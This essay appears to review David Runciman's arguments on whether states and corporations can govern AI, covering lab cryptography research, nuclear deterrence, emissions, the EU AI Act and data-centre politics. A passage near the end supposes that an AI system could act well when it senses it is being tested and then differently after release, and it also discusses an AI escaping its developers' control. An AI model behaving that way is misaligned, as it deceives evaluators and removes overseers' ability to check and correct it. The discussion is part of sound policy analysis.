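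The second dispute was less public. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

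In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly reported these to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They announced no pause, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods, and Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they are restricting access to the research.

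The government therefore got much of what it wanted, apparently by asking. It may also have more control over the companies than it appears to. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in something like "a secret regulatory regime", although he doesn't say which models or under what authority. If he is right, this is strong evidence for Runciman's view, because a state that can stop a company from releasing its main product has considerable power over it even without winning the argument about cryptography.

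But the government was also relying on the companies to tell it what they had found. The NSA still needed Anthropic's cooperation, even though its parent department had broken with the company months earlier. Runciman's test, whether a company has an army or a currency, doesn't cover this dependence. Armies and banks both rely on encryption, so a company with no army or currency would still gain some power over both if it learned to break encryption.

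The companies' statement also noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". Washington can ask OpenAI and Anthropic to stop, and might be able to make them, but it can't do the same to a laboratory in China. The government and the companies both responded by urging everyone to replace the vulnerable encryption sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing their own by mid-2027, instead of several years later.

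## Whether democratic states can govern AI

Runciman looks to states to control AI, but he doesn't assume that they are benign. At Cambridge, someone who had to teach a course on whether AI is good or bad asked Lewis and Runciman which it was. Runciman replied that AI, like the modern state, is always both, and that the answer depends on "how we design institutions that control it".

This comes close to treating AI as a neutral tool, an idea he has since questioned. In July 2025 he and the philosopher Shannon Vallor discussed the belief that technology can be free of values in an episode of *Past Present Future*, part of a series on bad ideas. The two positions are compatible if the institutions that control AI include the companies that design it, because the companies' priorities will affect what they build. But his answer still relies heavily on institutions whose record he has just described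 as mixed.

### Four catastrophic risks

Runciman takes his list of dangers from the existential risk movement, whose members think we spend too little time on things with a small chance of ending everything. The dangers are AI killer robots, catastrophic climate change, a biological attack or accident, and nuclear war. He told Lewis that all four are in the hands of states and corporations, and that we currently neglect nuclear war the most.

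Runciman is right about nuclear war, since only nine states have the weapons. He points out that pressing the button achieves nothing without a vast organisation to turn the order into a launch, whereas people tend to imagine that a mad leader will start the war. He therefore advises against electing Donald Trump and also recommends changing the infrastructure.

His argument is weaker when applied to biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make an anthrax weapon before it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Such a group mainly lacks expertise, and an AI system might supply some of it. Governments, which license laboratories, and companies, which sell synthetic DNA, can make an attack harder, but that falls short of controlling the risk.

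AI falls somewhere in between. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and neither the developer nor a government can recall it.

### The game of chicken

Runciman thinks rival states have a reason to take people out of decisions about weapons. He explains this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both die. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn observed that a driver could win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver saw it.

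Under mutually assured destruction, each nuclear power deters the other by threatening to destroy it in return. The threat is weakened because a leader whose country is already doomed may see no purpose in killing millions more people. Runciman told Lewis that a robot "won't have qualms". Each side therefore wants the other to believe that it has fewer humans involved in retaliation. He thinks this is why China is investing in AI weapons, with a confrontation over Taiwan in mind, and that its arms race with the United States rests on the same logic.

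The logic is sound, but it probably applies less to nuclear weapons than he suggests. Suppose the winner gains 1 point, a side that gives way alone loses 1, both sides lose 100 in a crash, and neither gains or loses if both give way. If your rival thinks you will give way with probability *p*, its expected score is *p* − 100(1 − *p*) for holding firm and −(1 − *p*) for giving way. Holding firm is better only when *p* is above 0.99. So a rival that sees even a 2% chance that you would retaliate will back down, and a human leader can easily create that much doubt.

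If a crash means losing only 2 points, the threshold falls to 0.5, and your rival will hold firm unless it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that you will too. These numbers are invented, but in general, the less terrible the crash, the more a state gains by convincing its rival that it can't back down. The pressure to automate should therefore be greater for drones and ships around Taiwan than for nuclear missiles.

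The history of nuclear weapons also fits his account badly. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order retaliation if an attack had killed its leaders. The Soviets kept officers in the process and kept the system secret, although a commitment can only help win a game of chicken if the opponent knows about it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can easily check that the other is complying, and the agreement did not cover other weapons, but it was the opposite of the signal Runciman expected.

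Lewis brought up an old thought experiment in which the nuclear codes are inside a bodyguard's heart, so a president who wanted to launch would first have to kill the bodyguard in person. Runciman asked whether she thought Trump wouldn't do it. His joke points to a difficulty in his own position. He usually sees impersonal government as a protection against dangerous people, but in the game of chicken the danger comes from removing the people who might hesitate. Perhaps rules are better for decisions that a state makes often and can correct, while a decision it can make only once needs somebody who can refuse.

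### A hundred corporations

Runciman would rather rewire 100 corporations than change everyone's habits. He estimated to Lewis that these corporations are responsible, mostly indirectly, for 70% of carbon emissions. That is about right for industrial emissions, and it matches *The Carbon Majors Report* (2017), which Paul Griffin wrote for CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from companies. Griffin traced 71% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 to 100 fossil fuel producers. The total excludes farming and deforestation, so the producers' share of all emissions is smaller. About nine-tenths of the emissions Griffin attributed to them came from burning the fuel after they had sold it, which includes exhaust from people's cars.

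An oil company can't make petrol that burns without producing carbon dioxide, so it can cut most of these emissions only by selling less. Its customers will then look for another supplier unless they have some other way to get to work, which brings back the habits that Runciman hoped to avoid. Many of the 100 producers also aren't corporations in the usual sense. Griffin counted China's coal industry as a single producer and put it first, with about 14% of the emissions. Saudi Aramco, Gazprom and the National Iranian Oil Company came next. Governments control all three, so rewiring these producers would require rewiring the governments.

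The parallel works better for AI than for climate change. AI involves fewer companies, and a developer can change how its model behaves for every user at once, without users having to form new habits. But if one developer holds back, its customers can go to a competitor, just as drivers can. A single government can deal with this if it can regulate all the competitors. Otherwise it needs an agreement with other governments, which are also playing chicken.

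Lewis suggested nuclear treaties as a model for AI. They are an encouraging precedent, since the world has far fewer warheads than in the 1980s. But compliance was easier to check with missiles, because inspectors could count them and watch their silos by satellite. Inspectors could probably find the large data centres that run AI, but would have a harder time finding out what the computers inside were doing.

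### Which machines we might lose control of

In his *Guardian* essay of August 2023, Runciman wrote that there was a chance "we will lose control of the intelligent systems we have built". He asked whether systems much smarter than us would still obey us, or care about us at all. In November he told Lewis that if any of the four catastrophes comes, including the killer robots, it will be because we lost control of the political and economic machines that organise our world, not "because we lost control of the killer robots".

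Runciman probably hadn't changed his mind, because the August essay already contained both views. Elsewhere in that essay, he called it fanciful to suppose that machines would choose to phase us out, since they lack that kind of agency, and wrote that the matter is still up to us, our states and our corporations. In the introduction to *The Handover*, however, he wrote that AIs were starting to code themselves and that this would make them much smarter than us, "maybe very quickly". In the publicity for The Bunker that September, he asked, "What happens if we lose control of these things?", where "these things" could mean states or AI.

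The two remarks are best reconciled as descriptions of different stages of one disaster. A company racing its rivals might release a system it doesn't understand. If the government fails to stop the company, and the system then does harm that nobody can halt, people have lost control first of the company and then of the system. On this reading, Runciman's November remark is mainly good advice to intervene early.

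The claim is less useful as an explanation, because after any disaster someone can find an institution that should have prevented it. A meaningful claim has to rule something out, and this one should at least rule out losing control of AI under well-run institutions.

People might lose control of an AI system without losing control of the company that built it or the state that regulates it. Developers haven't yet solved the alignment problem, which is to make an AI system pursue what the people responsible for it intend. If a careful company tests a system under an honest regulator, the system could behave well because it can tell that it is being tested, then behave differently after its release. Runciman could reply that a good institution wouldn't release a system it couldn't reliably check. But then his view depends on whether anyone can check, which is a technical question that can't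 be answered from the history of the state.

I think nuclear weapons are a misleading guide here.

A warhead can't launch itself, so the organisation around it is what matters. An AI agent that can write and run its own software depends less on the people around it, although it still needs computers and electricity that somebody pays for.

Smith, in *Cyborgs Old & New*, raises a similar difficulty while praising *The Handover*. He writes that climate change and nuclear war could extinguish humanity, but that AI might replace it. He also thinks AI could come to undermine states and corporations by acting on its own initiative. Yet he finds that Runciman's history makes AI look less radically new than newspaper columnists suggest. These judgements are hard to reconcile. States and companies have always needed people to staff them, which has given people some control over them. We would have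 no such control over an AI system that could do without us, and we could learn little about it from our centuries of living with states. Runciman's history is therefore a better guide to the companies that build AI than to a system that has escaped their control.

Smith takes from Runciman the view that states and corporations are our best means of restraining AI, but he thinks both are using it in ways that undermine our freedom, and that they look unlikely to contain it. His main conclusion is that we have to repair these institutions while also asking them to take on the difficult task of restraining AI. He warns against trying to put a human back in charge by backing a charismatic populist or a technology executive with "Caesarean ambitions".

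Judging by his podcast, Runciman has kept his attention on institutions. In February 2026 he recorded three conversations about nuclear war with S. M. Amadae, the last of which covered how nuclear war interacts with other existential risks, from climate change to AI. He followed them with four episodes on the collapse of societies with Luke Kemp, the author of *Goliath's Curse*. The advertised questions for the final episode included what makes states and corporations "the agents of doom" and how humans can fight back. An earlier episode in the series considered whether modern states are any different from the criminal enterprises that preceded them, a question closer to Eagleton's view of the state than to the one in *The Handover*.

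### Better answers and worse accountability

Even a state that could control AI might do so without involving its citizens. According to Eagleton, Runciman sets out a choice in the book. States could give AI systems more political power, which would produce "better answers" to policy questions but "worse accountability", or they could give the public a larger part in decisions, which would improve accountability but produce worse answers.

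Eagleton suspects that Runciman wants to keep power away from people he regards as an unthinking crowd, and cites Runciman's discussion of the Iraq war as evidence. The British public rightly doubted that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but Runciman argues that crowds are not wise about questions like the wider consequences of Britain's involvement. Eagleton takes him to mean that such decisions are better left to the state.

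Runciman has a point about crowds. A large group can be more accurate than its members when each knows a little and their mistakes cancel out. Most people know nothing independent about whether a particular AI model could help someone make a weapon, so averaging their guesses won't help. But Iraq is a poor argument for the alternative, because the government was wrong about the weapons and did badly on the consequences too. And experts can't settle for everyone else how much risk to accept in return for faster progress.

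Accountability also helps states get better answers, because officials who may lose their jobs have a reason to find their mistakes. This makes the choice between the two less stark. Runciman has shown interest in improving public participation, and in September 2025 he discussed citizens' assemblies with Claudia Chwalisz, who runs an organisation that promotes them. In these assemblies, people chosen by lot consider a political question. They can hear from experts before they decide, so an assembly might give up less accuracy than a referendum would.

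Eagleton also quotes a line from the book that is hard to reconcile with Runciman's advice to design better institutions: "We get to choose between an imperfect state or no state at all." If this means only that no state will ever be perfect, it is true and harmless. Eagleton takes it to mean that attempts to make the state more responsive are bound to fail. On that reading, there would be little point in telling an audience that everything depends on how we design institutions.

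### Laws, presidents and voters

Runciman thinks people instinctively see the state as their protector. He told Lewis that most people polled during the Covid pandemic thought the restrictions didn't go far enough, and she recalled that about 20% had wanted a 9 p.m. curfew. This suggests that voters would support strict controls on AI once it had frightened them, but there is less reason to expect their support when a danger has to be dealt with in advance.

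The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from the companies that make these models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine the companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are the kind of rewiring that Runciman had in mind, and they rely on control of access to a market, not on an army. But the Commission gained them more than five years after it proposed the Act.

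The Act also has gaps in the areas that matter most to his argument. It exempts military and national security uses, so it does nothing about the game of chicken. Its exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market means it may not cover a system that does harm during development.

In the United States, a change of president can easily undo a policy. In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Runciman had told Lewis that the great thing about the American state is that it is an impersonal machine and "the presidents come and go". But a policy made by executive order can end when a president leaves, whereas a law from Congress would have been harder to repeal.

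If VandeHei is right that the American government has been quietly blocking or delaying unreleased models, it has not given up control since then. Officials may be making good decisions, but voters can't judge decisions they don't know about. This would therefore be a real case of the bargain Runciman describes, with people rather than AI systems providing the answers.

Voters have more influence over data centres, which they can see. In June 2023 Democrats in Prince William County, Virginia, refused to renominate the chair of the county board, Ann Wheeler, who had supported an enormous data-centre development near a Civil War battlefield. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of another large project, after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. Both are good examples of people using their say, as Runciman urged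 them to. But they were deciding only where a company could build, not what its models would do. In Tucson they didn't fully decide even that, because the developer changed the cooling system to use less water and continued with plans for the same land, which remained outside the city limits.
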